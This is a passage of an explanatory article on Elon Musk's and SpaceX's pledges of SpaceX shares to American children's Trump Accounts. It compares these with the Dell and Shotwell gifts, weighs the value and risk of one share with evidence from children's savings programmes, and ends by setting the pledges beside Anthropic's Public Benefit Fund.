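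The same cut-off will keep Musk's share from far more children. About 4 million people born in 2009 will turn 18 during 2027. Their growth period ends on 31 December 2026, and after that a charity can no longer send them a share through the Treasury. They can add to the account only under the ordinary IRA rules, which require them to have their own earnings. Yet all but those born on 1 January will still be "kids" at the start of 2027, the year Musk named, and about half will still be 17 in mid-June, when he plans to make his gift.

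The requirement for a Social Security number excludes some children of every age. The law uses the child tax credit's definition, which accepts numbers issued to citizens and to people whose immigration status allows them to work, so a child with a green card can qualify. The IRS noted in March 2026 that the test for opening an account is less restrictive than the test for the $1,000 government payment, which requires citizenship, although Western CPE describes the accounts themselves as open only to citizens. Children living in the country illegally cannot get a number, and neither can many who live there legally on a parent's temporary work or student visa. A few families, including some Amish, do without numbers for religious reasons.

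The Treasury may also have missed some children who do qualify. The law allows it to identify them from tax returns "or otherwise", and parents with very low incomes often do not file returns. If the Treasury relied mainly on returns, some of the country's poorest children probably lack accounts, though their parents can still apply.

Babies are a smaller problem because the Treasury expects to open about 2 million accounts automatically for each new birth year, on top of those that parents request. A child born in early 2027 could have an account by June, but the word "currently" in SpaceX's promise may exclude that child from both gifts.

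Families who object to the programme may find it hard to stay out. Almazora mentions a survey in which more than a quarter of mothers planned to opt out, but it was taken before automatic enrolment, when families could stay out by not applying. The Treasury now opens accounts without an application, and a charity can put SpaceX stock into a child's account even if the parents never claim it.

### Could Musk deliver the shares another way?

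Musk could put the shares into custodial brokerage accounts, which an adult manages until the child comes of age. Western CPE notes that families can use this money before the child turns 18. The child pays capital gains tax on any profit, though the "kiddie tax" applies the parents' rate to larger investment income. Parents could sell the share whenever they judged it best for the child. The index-fund restriction would not apply.

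But an adult has to open each custodial account. The Treasury expected only about half of eligible children to have Trump Accounts if parents had to apply, even though some of those accounts would come with $1,000. If one SpaceX share attracted the same response, about 36 million children would get one. Brokers would have to check the identities of millions of adults and children, and Musk would need a way to stop anyone from claiming a child's share twice. He would also lose the tax deduction he could get by giving through a charity.

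Direct registration would avoid the brokers. SpaceX's transfer agent, the firm that keeps its list of shareholders, would record each child as an owner, normally with an adult as custodian. The agent would need the names, addresses and tax numbers of 72 million children. The government has most of that information but cannot simply hand it over, so SpaceX would have to ask the families. It would then have to keep the records up to date for years and send the notices owed to shareholders. Even at $1 per child per year, the records and notices would cost $72 million a year. If a family moved and lost touch, state law could eventually require SpaceX to turn the share over to the state as unclaimed property.

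Musk could avoid the legal doubt about donated stock by having a charity sell the shares and give the cash to the Treasury. The money would go into the same accounts, and the trustee would invest it in index funds. The charity would owe little or no tax on the sale. However, the children would then own a small piece of the whole American stock market instead of the SpaceX share Musk promised them.

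None of these alternatives reaches as many children as Trump Accounts, but Musk could use one to fill the gap for people born in 2009. Many of them will be adults by June 2027 and able to open ordinary brokerage accounts, and the rest could use custodial accounts. Giving each of those 4 million people a share directly would cost Musk about $530 million at the early December price.

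## What do the earlier gifts by the Dells and Gwynne Shotwell show?

Michael and Susan Dell's $6.25 billion cash gift has shown that the Treasury can put a donation into tens of millions of children's accounts, including accounts that no parent has claimed. Nobody has yet done the same with stock. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, may be the first, with more than 2 million shares due to reach children in December 2026. On 8 December, Tronco still described her first distribution as "set for December", so the shares had probably not arrived.

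| | The Dells | Shotwell | Musk's own share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledged | December 2025 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
| Each child gets | $250 in an index fund | One SpaceX share | One SpaceX share |
| Number of children | 25 million | More than 2 million | Up to about 70 million |
| Total at $132 a share | $6.25 billion (cash) | About $265 million | Up to about $9.2 billion |
| Delivery | Complete by 1 December 2026 | Planned for December 2026 | Planned for June 2027 |

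### How the Dells chose 25 million children

The Dells originally pledged $250 to each of the first 25 million children aged 10 and under who lived in ZIP codes (US postal areas) with a median income below $150,000, according to the White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America's Kids*. The gift covers children born from 2016 through 2024 because the Dells wanted to help those too old for the government's $1,000.

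Donors can choose children by where they live, but not by what their parents earn. The Dells therefore used the median income of the ZIP code as a substitute for family income, so the $250 goes to rich families in poor ZIP codes but not to poor families in rich ones. According to *Michael and Susan Dell donate $6.25 billion*, the couple thought ZIP codes were the "clearest way" to reach the greatest number of children.

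Michael Dell also said he was trying to reach the children who needed the money most. The income limit does little to achieve that, since the gift would reach nearly 80% of children in the age group, across 75% of the country's ZIP codes (Michigan Public, 2025).

Limiting the Dells' gift to the "first 25 million" children could have made it less fair, because parents originally had to sign up and the best-informed families would probably have done so first. As late as July 2026, *Michael Dell celebrates America's 250th birthday with gift* (Koch, 2026) described it as a gift to the first 25 million qualifying children to enrol.

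Because enrolment was automatic, families did not have to queue. Dell said on 12 October that the money had gone to the lowest-income ZIP codes first, up to a total of 25 million accounts. About 33 million babies were born in the US in those nine years, and nearly 80% of that is roughly 26 million, so slightly more children may have qualified than the gift could cover. Any who missed out would have lived in the better-off qualifying ZIP codes.

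A donor can also choose a much smaller area. Frank Bisignano, who runs the IRS, gave $250 to every child aged 2 to 8 in the Brooklyn ZIP code where he grew up. In *A stranger put $250 in my child's bank account* (Weinstock, 2026), one father there recalls that his son had already received the Dells' $250 when a notification arrived naming Bisignano, whom the father had never heard of.

### How much have the Dells paid?

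By the government's count, all of the Dells' gift has been paid out. *Trump Account holders may receive $250 Dell grant starting Monday* (Dickler, 2026) reports that the first deposits went out on 31 August, to accounts that parents in Texas had already activated. *Dell $250 Donation May Be in Your Child's New Trump Account* (Bramwell, 2026) gives the start as 9 October, probably referring to the much larger round of payments that followed automatic enrolment.

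On 8 October Dell wrote that 25 million children would have the money "by tomorrow". Inside the Suits' *Said 25 million children would have his $250 by the next day* compared his post with White House figures. On 7 October the White House had counted $2.6 billion in gifts from all philanthropists combined, and on 1 December it said the Dells had deposited the full $6.25 billion. The Dells must therefore have deposited at least $3.65 billion, or $250 for each of 14.6 million children, between those dates. It is unknown whether that took two days or eight weeks, and the figures come from the administration that promotes the accounts, not from an audit.

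Most families have not claimed the accounts that hold the money. In late November Dell wrote that over 90% of the gift was unclaimed, which implies more than 22 million accounts. He said that at about 10,000 activations a day, parents would take nearly seven years to claim them all (Hong, 2026, *Michael Dell put $250 in 25 million kids' Trump accounts*). The money stays invested in the S&P 500, so the children do not lose it while their parents delay.

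Primack (2026), in *Trump Accounts are catching on, but slowly*, suggests three reasons for the delay. Many parents do not know about the accounts, and the Treasury does not appear to have paid for any advertising. Some parents dislike the president's name on them. The app also requires a lot of clicks, photographs and personal information. One father told Hong's magazine, *Fortune*, that he would rather put $1,000 of his own money into a different account for his daughter.

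Claims then jumped over the Thanksgiving weekend. Primack says people largely attributed the jump to the promised SpaceX stock, but Dell's complaint about unclaimed money also spread widely that weekend and may have contributed. In early December, Brad Gerstner reported a pace of 3 million claims a week. At that rate, parents would claim the roughly 60 million automatic accounts in about five months, but the pace followed a burst of publicity and may not last.

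The Dell gift shows that Musk's gift could reach children without their parents having to do anything, but millions of parents may not notice that it has arrived.

### Shotwell's gift, from July to December

Shotwell and her husband, Robert, announced their gift on X in early July, days after the Treasury said it would accept stock and nearly three months before it published the rules. They would give one SpaceX share to each of more than 2 million children aged 11 to 17 in lower-income areas. Shotwell wrote in *My husband and I are honored and thrilled to participate* (2026) that there would be "a bit more emphasis" on children near the couple's home in central Texas. President Trump valued the gift at $325 million.

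Lake reported in October, after the rules came out, that Shotwell was still the only donor to have announced a major gift of stock, though Treasury documents mentioned interest from others.

On 30 October Shotwell gave more details. Reuters' *SpaceX's Shotwell says 2 million shares to be gifted* (2026) reported that her shares were moving into escrow, where a third party would hold them until delivery. The first round would go to children in ZIP codes with a median family income of $57,000 or less, and in ZIP codes with too few residents for the Census Bureau to report a figure. Families would get a notice by the following Monday. *SpaceX COO Gwynne Shotwell to donate 2 million shares* (Sunil, 2026) reported that they could also check with Invest America, a nonprofit that promotes the accounts, whether they qualified.

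Shotwell said she would finalise a second gift within a few weeks. It would cover children of the same ages in military families serving overseas, in foster care, or in counties near her Texas home with a median family income of up to $90,000.

The Treasury's rules, as Almazora described them, let donors select recipients by birth year and geography, but the foster children have neither in common. If the Treasury approves this group anyway, donors may have more freedom than the rules suggest, and SpaceX might be able to restrict its own gift to accounts that parents have claimed. A refusal would strengthen the case for reading "currently active" broadly.

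Shotwell's gift seems to have gone reasonably well so far. She made a loose promise in July, and by the end of October she had published an age range, an income limit and a delivery month. The main risk is a delay past 31 December, the cut-off for children born in 2009, who make up about one in seven of the age group. A delay of a few weeks would leave nearly 300,000 of them without a share.

### Is cash or stock the better gift?

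#### Who bears the price risk?

The Dells promised a fixed $250 per child. If a donor's wealth is in company stock and the price halves before payment, the donor must sell twice as many shares to keep such a promise, but each child still gets $250.

Shotwell promised a fixed number of shares, so the children gain or lose with the share price from the day of the pledge. Lake put the gift at about $330 million in early October. Two months later it was worth about $265 million, a fifth less, and Shotwell did not have to make up the difference.

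Both gifts can lose value after delivery, but the Dells' money is spread over about 500 companies, while a SpaceX share depends on one. Most families also cannot sell the share straight away. Shotwell's recipients will have a shorter wait than most of Musk's because they are older. If the shares arrive in December, the average wait across the seven birth years is about three years.

#### What does the donor save?

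Giving stock looks better for a donor's taxes than selling it and giving the cash. Lake (2026), in *SpaceX's Gwynne Shotwell is trying a new kind of billionaire philanthropy*, calls the tax arithmetic appealing for rich founders, who avoid the capital gains tax they would owe if they sold the shares first.

But the donor would save just as much tax if a foundation sold Shotwell's or Musk's stock and sent cash to the accounts, because the saving comes from giving shares to the charity. Tax therefore explains why a founder would give stock to a foundation, but it is a poor reason for making children hold it. The better explanations are that the donor wants families to own part of the company, or does not want a foundation to sell a large block of shares at once.

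#### Which is faster?

The Dells' first payments came almost nine months after their pledge, but only eight weeks after the accounts opened for contributions. Shotwell's shares will have taken about five months if they arrive in December, even though she is giving to less than a tenth as many children as the Dells. More than half of that time was spent waiting for rules that a cash donor did not need.

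Musk's gift should not face the same delay, because the rules now exist. The lockup on his shares is a separate obstacle, which he could have avoided by giving cash if he had money from another source.

### Can donors use these gifts to buy goodwill?

A donor who chooses where a gift goes can favour places where a company wants public support. SpaceX tests rocket engines at McGregor and makes Starlink equipment at Bastrop, both in central Texas, and Shotwell's second gift has a more generous income limit for counties near her home. A child in one of those counties could get a share if the county's median family income were $80,000, but a child in a similar county in Ohio would not. Parents are also likely to know who made the gift, if the notification Weinstock received is typical.

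But Shotwell's gift mainly goes to poorer areas. Its first round applies a single nationwide income limit of $57,000, far stricter than the Dells' $150,000. The 2 million children covered are only about 7% of the roughly 30 million aged 11 to 17 in the US. SpaceX can have little business in most of the places where these children live.

That is a convincing defence of the first round. It is less convincing for the Texas counties, because the higher limit lets in better-off areas only if they are near Shotwell's home. Wanting to help one's neighbours is an ordinary motive for charity, and Bisignano did much the same in Brooklyn. But outsiders cannot easily separate that motive from SpaceX's interests. Shotwell's October post also did not say how many Texas children she would include.

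Musk's pledge largely avoids the problem because he and SpaceX have promised shares to children everywhere. Any goodwill they gain would be national.

### Does 2 million prove anything about 70 million?

If Shotwell's shares arrive, the Treasury will have approved SpaceX stock, accepted it from a charity and recorded it in children's accounts. Musk needs the Treasury to do all three. Many of the children Shotwell chose probably have unclaimed accounts, so her gift could also show whether those accounts can receive stock as well as cash.

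The Dells' gift reached 25 million accounts, which makes the number of accounts less of a worry for Musk's pledge. His would need almost three times as many entries, but each is only a line in the trustee's records. Giving shares adds some work, such as passing on dividends and tracking when each child may sell.

We will learn little from Shotwell's gift about the effect on the stock price. Two million shares are about 0.015% of SpaceX, against roughly 1% for the November announcement, so every recipient could sell without moving the price much. We should learn more about whether families want to keep the stock. From January, the 17-year-olds who received a share will be free to sell it, and the proportion who do would be the first real evidence.

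Successful delivery of Shotwell's gift would not settle the legal question either. She relies on the same disputed Treasury rule as Musk, and even if nobody sues over her $265 million gift, a court could still reject the rule for one worth billions.

Shotwell's gift may come too late to serve as a trial run for SpaceX's, because Musk hopes the company's first shares will also go out in December. The Treasury would then have little chance to find problems in a rollout to 2 million accounts before starting one to up to 70 million. Musk's own shares are not due until June 2027, so he should have six months to learn from both gifts.

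## What would one share do for a child?

If the stock returned 5% a year, a SpaceX share worth $146 would grow to about $350 by the time a newborn turned 18. A child who is 13 now would have about $190 at 18. Neither sum would pay for much, and a single stock could lose most of its value before the family was free to sell it. A better argument for the gift is that owning something early can raise what parents and children expect of the future. A randomised trial in Oklahoma partly supports that idea, but each newborn in the trial received $1,000 in a college savings account, much more than the value of one share.

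### What would the share be worth at 18?

The table uses SpaceX's October price of $146. The newborn holds the share for 18 years and the 13-year-old for five.

| What the stock does | Newborn, before tax | Newborn, after tax | 13-year-old, before tax | 13-year-old, after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns 0% a year | $146 | $128 | $146 | $128 |
| Returns 5% a year | $351 | $309 | $186 | $164 |
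| Returns 10% a year | $812 | $714 | $235 | $207 |
| Falls 80% and stays there | $29 | $26 | $29 | $26 |

After the growth period, a Trump Account generally follows the rules for a traditional IRA, according to the IRS, so the owner pays income tax on withdrawals. The whole withdrawal is taxable, including the original $146, because nobody paid income tax on the share when it went in. Selling the stock inside the account triggers no tax, contrary to Brady's statement that recipients will owe it when they sell.

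The table assumes a 12% tax rate, which a single person pays in 2026 on taxable income between about $12,400 and $50,400. Many 18-year-olds would owe less. A dependent with no other income could withdraw up to $1,350 without owing income tax. Anyone under 59½ would still owe a 10% penalty unless the money goes towards an approved purpose, such as college or a first home. On the newborn's $812, the penalty would be $81.

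The 10% row assumes SpaceX matches the long-run record of the whole US market. *The last century was great for US stocks* (Morrow, 2026) reports that US stocks returned an average of 10.1% a year from 1926 to 2025, as calculated by Hendrik Bessembinder, a finance professor at Arizona State University. It also reports that inflation ran at roughly 3% over that period. If inflation continues at 3%, the newborn's $812 would buy what $477 buys today.

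An 80% fall is unusual for a company of SpaceX's size but not far-fetched. Amazon lost more than 90% of its value between 1999 and 2001, and Tesla, which Musk also runs, lost more than 70% between late 2021 and early 2023. Both recovered, but a stock that has fallen 80% must rise fivefold to regain its old price, which takes about 17 years at 10% a year. If SpaceX fell that far just after the gift and then returned 10% a year, at 18 the newborn would have $162 and the 13-year-old would have $47.

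#### Is $150 of stock "nothing"?

Ray Madoff, the law professor who estimated Musk's tax saving, told Marketplace that $150 of SpaceX stock would do "nothing" for anybody.

For an 18-year-old, she is nearly right. In-state tuition at a public university averages roughly $12,000 a year. Even in the 10% case, the newborn's share would cover about 4% of one year's tuition after inflation. The second share promised in November would raise that to 8%.

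She is less clearly right about someone who leaves the money alone. At 10% a year, $146 becomes about $44,000 by the age of 60, or $7,500 in today's money. That would be a useful sum, but the owner would have to leave the account untouched for 60 years, and the return would have to match what American stocks earned over a very good century.

If Musk also kept his Thanksgiving promise of another share every year, a child who received the first at birth and the last at 17 would have 18 shares at 18. They would be worth $2,600 in total if the price never moved, $6,300 if it rose 5% a year and $14,600 if it rose 10%.

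### Why is one stock riskier than an index fund?

An index fund earns the average return of hundreds of companies. Most individual stocks do worse than that average, because a few stocks with enormous gains raise it.

*Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?* (Bessembinder, 2018) compared every US common stock in a standard database with Treasury bills, which are nearly riskless short-term loans to the government. Over their lifetimes, most stocks returned less than the bills. The best-performing 4% of companies accounted for the stock market's entire net gain over Treasury bills since 1926.

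*One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (Bessembinder, 2026) extended the study to the end of 2025. By then, the stock market had created $91 trillion more wealth for shareholders than Treasury bills would have. Of the 29,081 companies, 1,082 (3.7%) accounted for all of it, and 46 accounted for half. The median stock lost 6.9% over its lifetime, while the mean return was above 30,000%.

About 41% of companies beat Treasury bills, but the combined gains of most of them only offset the losses at the other 59%.

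The lopsided results come partly from compounding. Suppose a stock has an even chance each year of rising 50% or falling 40%. After two years, it has a 25% chance of being up 125%, a 50% chance of being down 10% and a 25% chance of being down 64%. The average is a gain of about 10%, but the chance of losing money is 75%. A child who owns one such stock will probably lose money, even though someone who owns hundreds of them gets close to the average.

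SpaceX is not typical of this sample, which includes thousands of small, young firms that soon failed. A company worth about $2 trillion is much less likely to disappear. But the problem remains among large companies. *Why Indexing Works* (2015) finds that a small random selection from an index of 500 stocks is far more likely to lag the index than to beat it, because it usually misses the extreme winners.

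SpaceX could be one of those winners. Very large firms have done extraordinarily well in recent years, and Bessembinder called SpaceX's first few days on the stock market "a case study of that" (W. P. Carey School of Business, *Best investments over the last 100 years*, 2026). But to return 10% a year for 18 years, SpaceX would have to reach a value of about $11 trillion, even if it issued no more shares. Bessembinder has also warned that spotting winners in hindsight is very different from identifying them in advance (Morrow, *46 firms accounted for half the wealth generated by the stock market*, 2026).

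How much the risk matters depends on what else is in the account. One share would make up about 13% of the account for a newborn who has the government's $1,000, and 37% for a child who has only the Dells' $250. For a child with no other money in the account, the share would be the entire balance.

A child who receives a share that later halves in value is still better off than one who received nothing. The fair comparison is with $146 in an index fund, which would have cost Musk about the same. Bessembinder's findings suggest the index fund would more often leave the child with more money.

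### What does being locked in add to the risk?

The five-year holding rule prevents a parent from swapping SpaceX for an index fund. It does not make SpaceX's share price more likely to fall. The account's own rules already keep a family from spending the money, since nobody can normally withdraw anything during the growth period.

The newborn's parents would have to wait five years to make that swap, and the 13-year-old's about four. Uncertainty about a stock's price grows roughly with the square root of time, so it is a little more than twice as large over five years as over one. *Why Indexing Works* uses 20% as a generic figure for a stock's yearly volatility, which works out to about 45% over five years. SpaceX is almost certainly more volatile than that, given how far its price has moved since June.

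Those early years could largely decide what the newborn ends up with. Suppose SpaceX falls 80% in the first five years, and the parents then move what is left into an index fund that returns 10% a year. The child would have $101 at 18, compared with $812 if the parents had been able to switch on the first day. If SpaceX tripled in those five years instead, switching then would leave the child with about $1,500, so being unable to sell earlier could benefit some families.

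The rule may also keep some parents from selling in a panic. The 30 stocks with the highest total returns in the century Bessembinder studied had a median return of only 13% a year. They made their owners rich mostly because they lasted 94 years on average. But holding them was so profitable only because the companies survived, and an owner who held a failing company's stock just as patiently lost the money.

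The risk could last longest for children whose parents never claim the account. Once the holding period ends, someone has to decide to sell. If nobody in the family manages the account, the share will probably go unsold until the child grows up and finds the account.

### What if a family does not want SpaceX?

Since parents cannot refuse donated stock, some will receive a share they do not want. They may object to SpaceX's military work or Musk's politics, or think the stock is overpriced.

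Brady notes that the Treasury has also moved to bar ESG funds, which choose companies partly on environmental and social grounds, so parents cannot use them to avoid companies they dislike. She calls gifts like Musk's forced ownership, which governments have usually used in a crisis, as when Washington took stakes in banks and carmakers during the financial crisis.

The comparison is a little strong, since the gift costs the family nothing. SpaceX receives no money for the shares, so an unwilling family would not be funding the company. But the objection is reasonable, and the Treasury could have addressed it cheaply by letting parents exchange the stock for index fund shares of equal value.

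Ignoring the account is not a good way to protest. If unclaimed accounts count as active, the share will arrive anyway, and the parents will just lose control over it. Jared Polis, Colorado's governor and a Trump critic, has urged parents to consider the accounts despite their political disagreements, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Critic Jared Polis Urges Parents To Put Politics Aside* (2026).

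The lack of choice causes a more practical problem for parents whose jobs restrict what their families can own. The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses SpaceX's launches, bars its employees and their minor children from holding stock in airlines, aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers. SpaceX sells Starlink equipment to airlines, so it might fall under that ban. An employee could then break the rule because of a gift they couldn't refuse. The agency could solve this with a waiver, but it would have to issue it before the shares arrived.

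Under an even stricter rule, auditors who work on a company's accounts cannot own any of its stock, and neither can their dependent children. If one of them receives stock as an unwanted gift, the auditor has 30 days to dispose of it once they know about it and have the right to sell. Other employers could copy this exception, which would suit a locked SpaceX share because the 30 days would not start until the share could be sold.

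### Who votes a child's share?

The trustee probably votes the share, unless the account agreement gives the vote to the parents. Ascensus' *IRS Proposes Rules Governing Trump Accounts, Including $1,000 Federal Pilot Contributions* says that under the rules proposed in March 2026, the adult responsible for an account can choose among eligible investments, move the account to another trustee and name a successor. The list doesn't include voting, probably because the accounts could then hold only index funds, whose managers vote the stock the funds own. The trustee for the first accounts is the bank BNY, according to the legal publisher Mondaq.

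Who casts the vote makes almost no difference. JBizNews' *Going Public, Staying in Command* reports that Musk controls about 5.22 billion Class B shares, which give him 52 billion votes. If all 70 million children received one share and voted together, he would still outvote them by more than 700 to one.

They have no vote on some decisions. Class B shareholders elect a majority of the board, according to SpaceX. The Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* explains that only Class B shareholders can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. He holds nearly all of the Class B stock.

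### Can a small stake change what a child expects?

Supporters of children's savings accounts argue that a parent who knows a child has money put away for college may start to assume that the child will go, and may save more and encourage the child at school. If they are right, Madoff's question leaves out the main benefit.

#### The trial in Oklahoma

The best evidence comes from SEED for Oklahoma Kids (SEED OK), a randomised trial that began in 2007 with newborns selected from the state's birth certificates. According to the Asset Funders Network, researchers gave 1,358 children an account with $1,000 in Oklahoma's college savings plan, while 1,346 in a control group received nothing. Parents in the first group did not have to apply.

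The families received more than the $1,000. *Child Development Accounts and the SEED for Oklahoma Kids Experiment* describes a $100 incentive for mothers who opened their own account and matching payments for lower-income families who saved. Both offers ran from 2008 to 2011. The programme also sent mailings about the accounts and made another deposit in 2019.

After 14 years, the original $1,000 had grown to $2,300, a return of about 6% a year. The Mott Foundation's *Seeding the future* reports that college savings, including money from the families, averaged $4,373. The typical family may have had less, because a few large savers can raise the average a great deal.

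Kim, Sherraden and colleagues found that the accounts had a positive effect on parents' expectations for their children's education between birth and age 4. In a follow-up survey in 2020, when the children were about 13, the parents were still more committed to higher education and to saving for it, according to Washington University, which runs the study.

Some results for the children were also encouraging. In *Effects of Child Development Accounts on early social-emotional development*, Huang, Sherraden and colleagues (2014) concluded that the accounts may help young children's social and emotional development, possibly by changing how their parents behave. The Mott Foundation reports that by their mid-teens, the children with accounts were more hopeful about the future, thought better of themselves as students and had stronger maths skills.

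But if the accounts help children by changing their parents, parenting should look different. *Economic Intervention and Parenting* compared 1,132 caregivers who had been offered the accounts with 1,098 who had not. In its main comparison, it found no significant differences on a scale of parenting stress or on six measures of parenting practices.

Random selection makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison of families who chose to save with those who did not. But the researchers measured many outcomes over many years, so a few could look positive by chance. Michael Sherraden, who leads the study, has long advocated such accounts, and the Mott Foundation helped pay for the research. The children turned 18 only in 2025, so it is too early to say whether the accounts will help more of them finish college.

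#### The British Child Trust Fund

The UK's Child Trust Funds were closer in scale to Musk's gift. They were for children born between September 2002 and January 2011, most of whom received £250 at birth, or £500 if their families were poor. The government paid £2 billion into 6.3 million accounts, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into Child Trust Funds* (2023). That is about £320 per account.

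Relatives, friends and others outside the government added money to 37% of the UK accounts between 2005 and 2010. The tax authority opened 28% of the accounts because the children's parents had not. Every child born in those years could have an account, so the UK has no equivalent of Oklahoma's control group, and nobody can say with the same confidence whether the money changed what families expected.

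The scheme does show that many children may not claim their money when they grow up. The first accounts matured in September 2020. By the following April, 175,000 young people had claimed their money and 145,000, or 45%, had not. The unclaimed share later fell. ClearScore's *How to find a Child Trust Fund* counts about 827,000 unclaimed accounts in April 2026, or 22% of matured accounts, with an average value of £2,310. HM Treasury, the finance ministry, has set up a taskforce to reunite the owners with their money.

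#### Does any of this apply to one SpaceX share?

Only a little of the Oklahoma evidence applies to a SpaceX share. The $1,000 deposit of 2007 would be about $1,600 in today's money, so one share is less than a tenth as large. The Oklahoma money was also meant for college, and parents got reminders about it in the mail for years, whereas a SpaceX share gives a child no reason to expect to go to college. The trial enrolled only newborns, so it offers almost no support for giving a share to a 13-year-old, whose family already has firm ideas about school and money.

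A share could still affect children in ways that the trial did not test. A 10-year-old who likes rockets may take more interest in a piece of SpaceX than in a college savings plan, and might learn something about investing by following its price. The Treasury hopes for something similar, saying that families may feel they have a stake in the company. That is plausible, but I expect the effect to be small, and if the share fell 80%, a child watching it might learn to avoid stocks altogether.

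None of this can happen if the family never finds out about the share. If 22% of the American accounts went unclaimed for years after the children turned 18, as in the UK, about 15 million people would be missing their money. The number could be higher because the US Treasury opened more than 60 million of the nearly 70 million accounts automatically, while the UK tax authority opened just over a quarter of the accounts there. It could also be lower, because the promise of free stock has already drawn attention to the American accounts.

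That attention may be worth more than the share. A parent who claims an account to get SpaceX stock may then add money, as many British families did. At a return of 5% a year, $10 a month from birth would grow to about $3,500 by age 18, ten times as much as the share. Families with money to spare are the most likely to do this, so the poorest children could benefit least.

Researchers may be able to measure some of this using the $57,000 income limit in the first round of Shotwell's gift. Families in ZIP codes just above and below the limit should be very similar, so a difference in how many claim their accounts or add savings would probably be due to the gift. The comparison will be clearest if her shares arrive well before SpaceX's. Once SpaceX's arrive, it can only measure what a second share adds to the first.

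## How does the pledge compare with Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund?

Anthropic's fund is about eight times as large as Musk's October pledge, but Anthropic has not said who will benefit or when, whereas Musk named the recipients and later gave a date. Anthropic put 5% of its shares into a subsidiary it owns, and those shares were worth about $75 billion just after its stock market listing in November 2026. Nothing obliges the company to give them away, and it could probably take them back.

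### What did Anthropic put into the fund?

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic's 18 October post, *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), says that most of its work towards that purpose happens inside the company. This work includes safety research, biomedical research and a discount on Claude for nonprofits, all of which also have commercial value. The fund is for spending that fits less easily into a business, such as large donations to nonprofits or "direct distributions to specific populations".

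One problem the fund might address, Anthropic said, is that AI could create enormous wealth and still leave many workers with unstable lives. The company had already committed $200 million to studying and responding to that problem, and it thought bolder measures might be necessary.

Eight days later Anthropic filed its S-1 registration document, which Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes and compares with the post. According to the filing, Anthropic contributed 846,840,960 shares, or 5% of its fully diluted shares as of 30 June 2026. The fully diluted count includes every share that would exist if all options and convertible securities became stock.

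The fund holds Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits as the Class A shares that the public can buy, but no vote. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class N shares generally convert to Class A when they pass to an unconnected buyer or recipient. A charity that received some would therefore usually get votes, but not much influence, because Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly control one special share with 50.1% of the general vote.

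The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic has in effect given the shares to itself. According to Token Runner, Anthropic doesn't count the shares as outstanding in its accounts while the fund holds them. Other shareholders are diluted only when shares leave the fund. If every share left, their combined portion of the company would shrink by nearly 5%. SpaceX's gift of one new share per child dilutes its investors by about 0.5%.

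It is unclear whether Anthropic's shareholders approved the contribution. The October post made the 5% "subject to stockholder approval", while the S-1 describes the contribution as complete. Token Runner found no mention of a vote in the filing and could not confirm that one took place. Shareholders of a private company can usually approve a decision by written consent, so a few large holders may have approved it that way during the intervening week. A Japanese report, 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出 株価が5割上がるごとに最大2％追加* (2026), says the final prospectus of 19 November also treats the contribution as complete, so the condition no longer seems to matter in practice.

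### How could the stake grow?

Anthropic's board may add up to 2% of the company's shares to the fund each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone, starting from the IPO price of $83.

| Milestone | Share price | Value of Anthropic at that price | Fund's stake, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | $83.00 | $1.5 trillion | 5% |
| First | $124.50 | $2.3 trillion | 7% |
| Second | $186.75 | $3.4 trillion | 9% |
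| Third | $280.13 | $5.1 trillion | 11% |

The last column follows Token Runner's arithmetic, which adds 2 points at each step. The real maximum is slightly lower, because every new share increases the total. If the fund has 5 shares out of 100 and the board adds 2 more, it has 7 out of 102, which is 6.9%. After three steps it would have about 10.5%. The IPO has already diluted the original stake in the same way. At $83 a share, the fund's holding was worth $70.3 billion, or 4.7% of a company valued at $1.5 trillion.

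The board can add shares only if the stock has closed above the milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days and its average price over the previous ten days is also above it. The stock first traded at $111.50 on 19 November (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*) and closed the next day at $88.91 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), so it needed to rise 40% to pass the first milestone. Even if it rose that much in early December, the board could not add shares before the spring of 2027.

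The board does not have to add anything when the price reaches a milestone. If it does, investors lose little compared with what they have gained. Someone whose $100 of stock had grown to $150 would have about $147 after the board issued the extra 2%.

Anthropic compared this arrangement with executive pay. Technology companies often promise their leaders more stock as the company's value rises, and Anthropic wrote that it was "directing that equity to the public benefit" instead. It named no executives, but Musk is the best-known recipient of such awards. His SpaceX awards could bring him another 1.3 billion shares, about 18 times the number needed to give every American child one.

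### Is a fifth of Anthropic going to the public?

Anthropic also announced that "roughly 20%" of its shares would serve the public good. Only the 5% in the fund was new. The other 15% or so combines two older commitments, and Anthropic has not published how it divides between them:

- The co-founders pledged, when they started the company, to donate 80% of their stock.
- Employees can pledge some of their own stock to charity, and Anthropic matches it with more. About half of them take part.

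The co-founders' part is the least certain. 日本時事新聞 reports that the final prospectus describes their pledge as voluntary, revocable and not legally binding. The amounts, dates and recipients could change with the founders' circumstances, their taxes or the stock market.

Anthropic recorded $541 million of expenses for its matching programme in 2025 and $2.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 6% of its operating expenses for that period. It issued 30.6 million matching shares in the first quarter of 2026 and another 28 million after September. Those two batches amount to only about a third of 1% of the company, so most of the 15% must consist of earlier matches and stock that founders and employees have yet to give.

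The 20% is a fair estimate of what might go to good causes if everyone keeps their word. Anthropic does not control this money, and the donors, rather than the public, will choose where most of it goes.

### What is the fund worth?

When Anthropic announced the fund, its most recent valuation was $965 billion, from a private funding round in May, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). At that valuation, 5% of the company was worth about $48 billion. Brady expected the IPO to value the company at $2 trillion, which would have made the 5% worth $100 billion. The Associated Press' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reported a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which put the 5% at $75 billion.

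The table divides each value by 72 million American children. Anthropic has not promised children anything, so the last column only puts the fund on the same scale as Musk's gift.

| Price used | Value of the fund's shares | Per American child |
|---|---|---|
| Private round, May 2026 | $48 billion | $670 |
| IPO price, 18 November | $70.3 billion | $976 |
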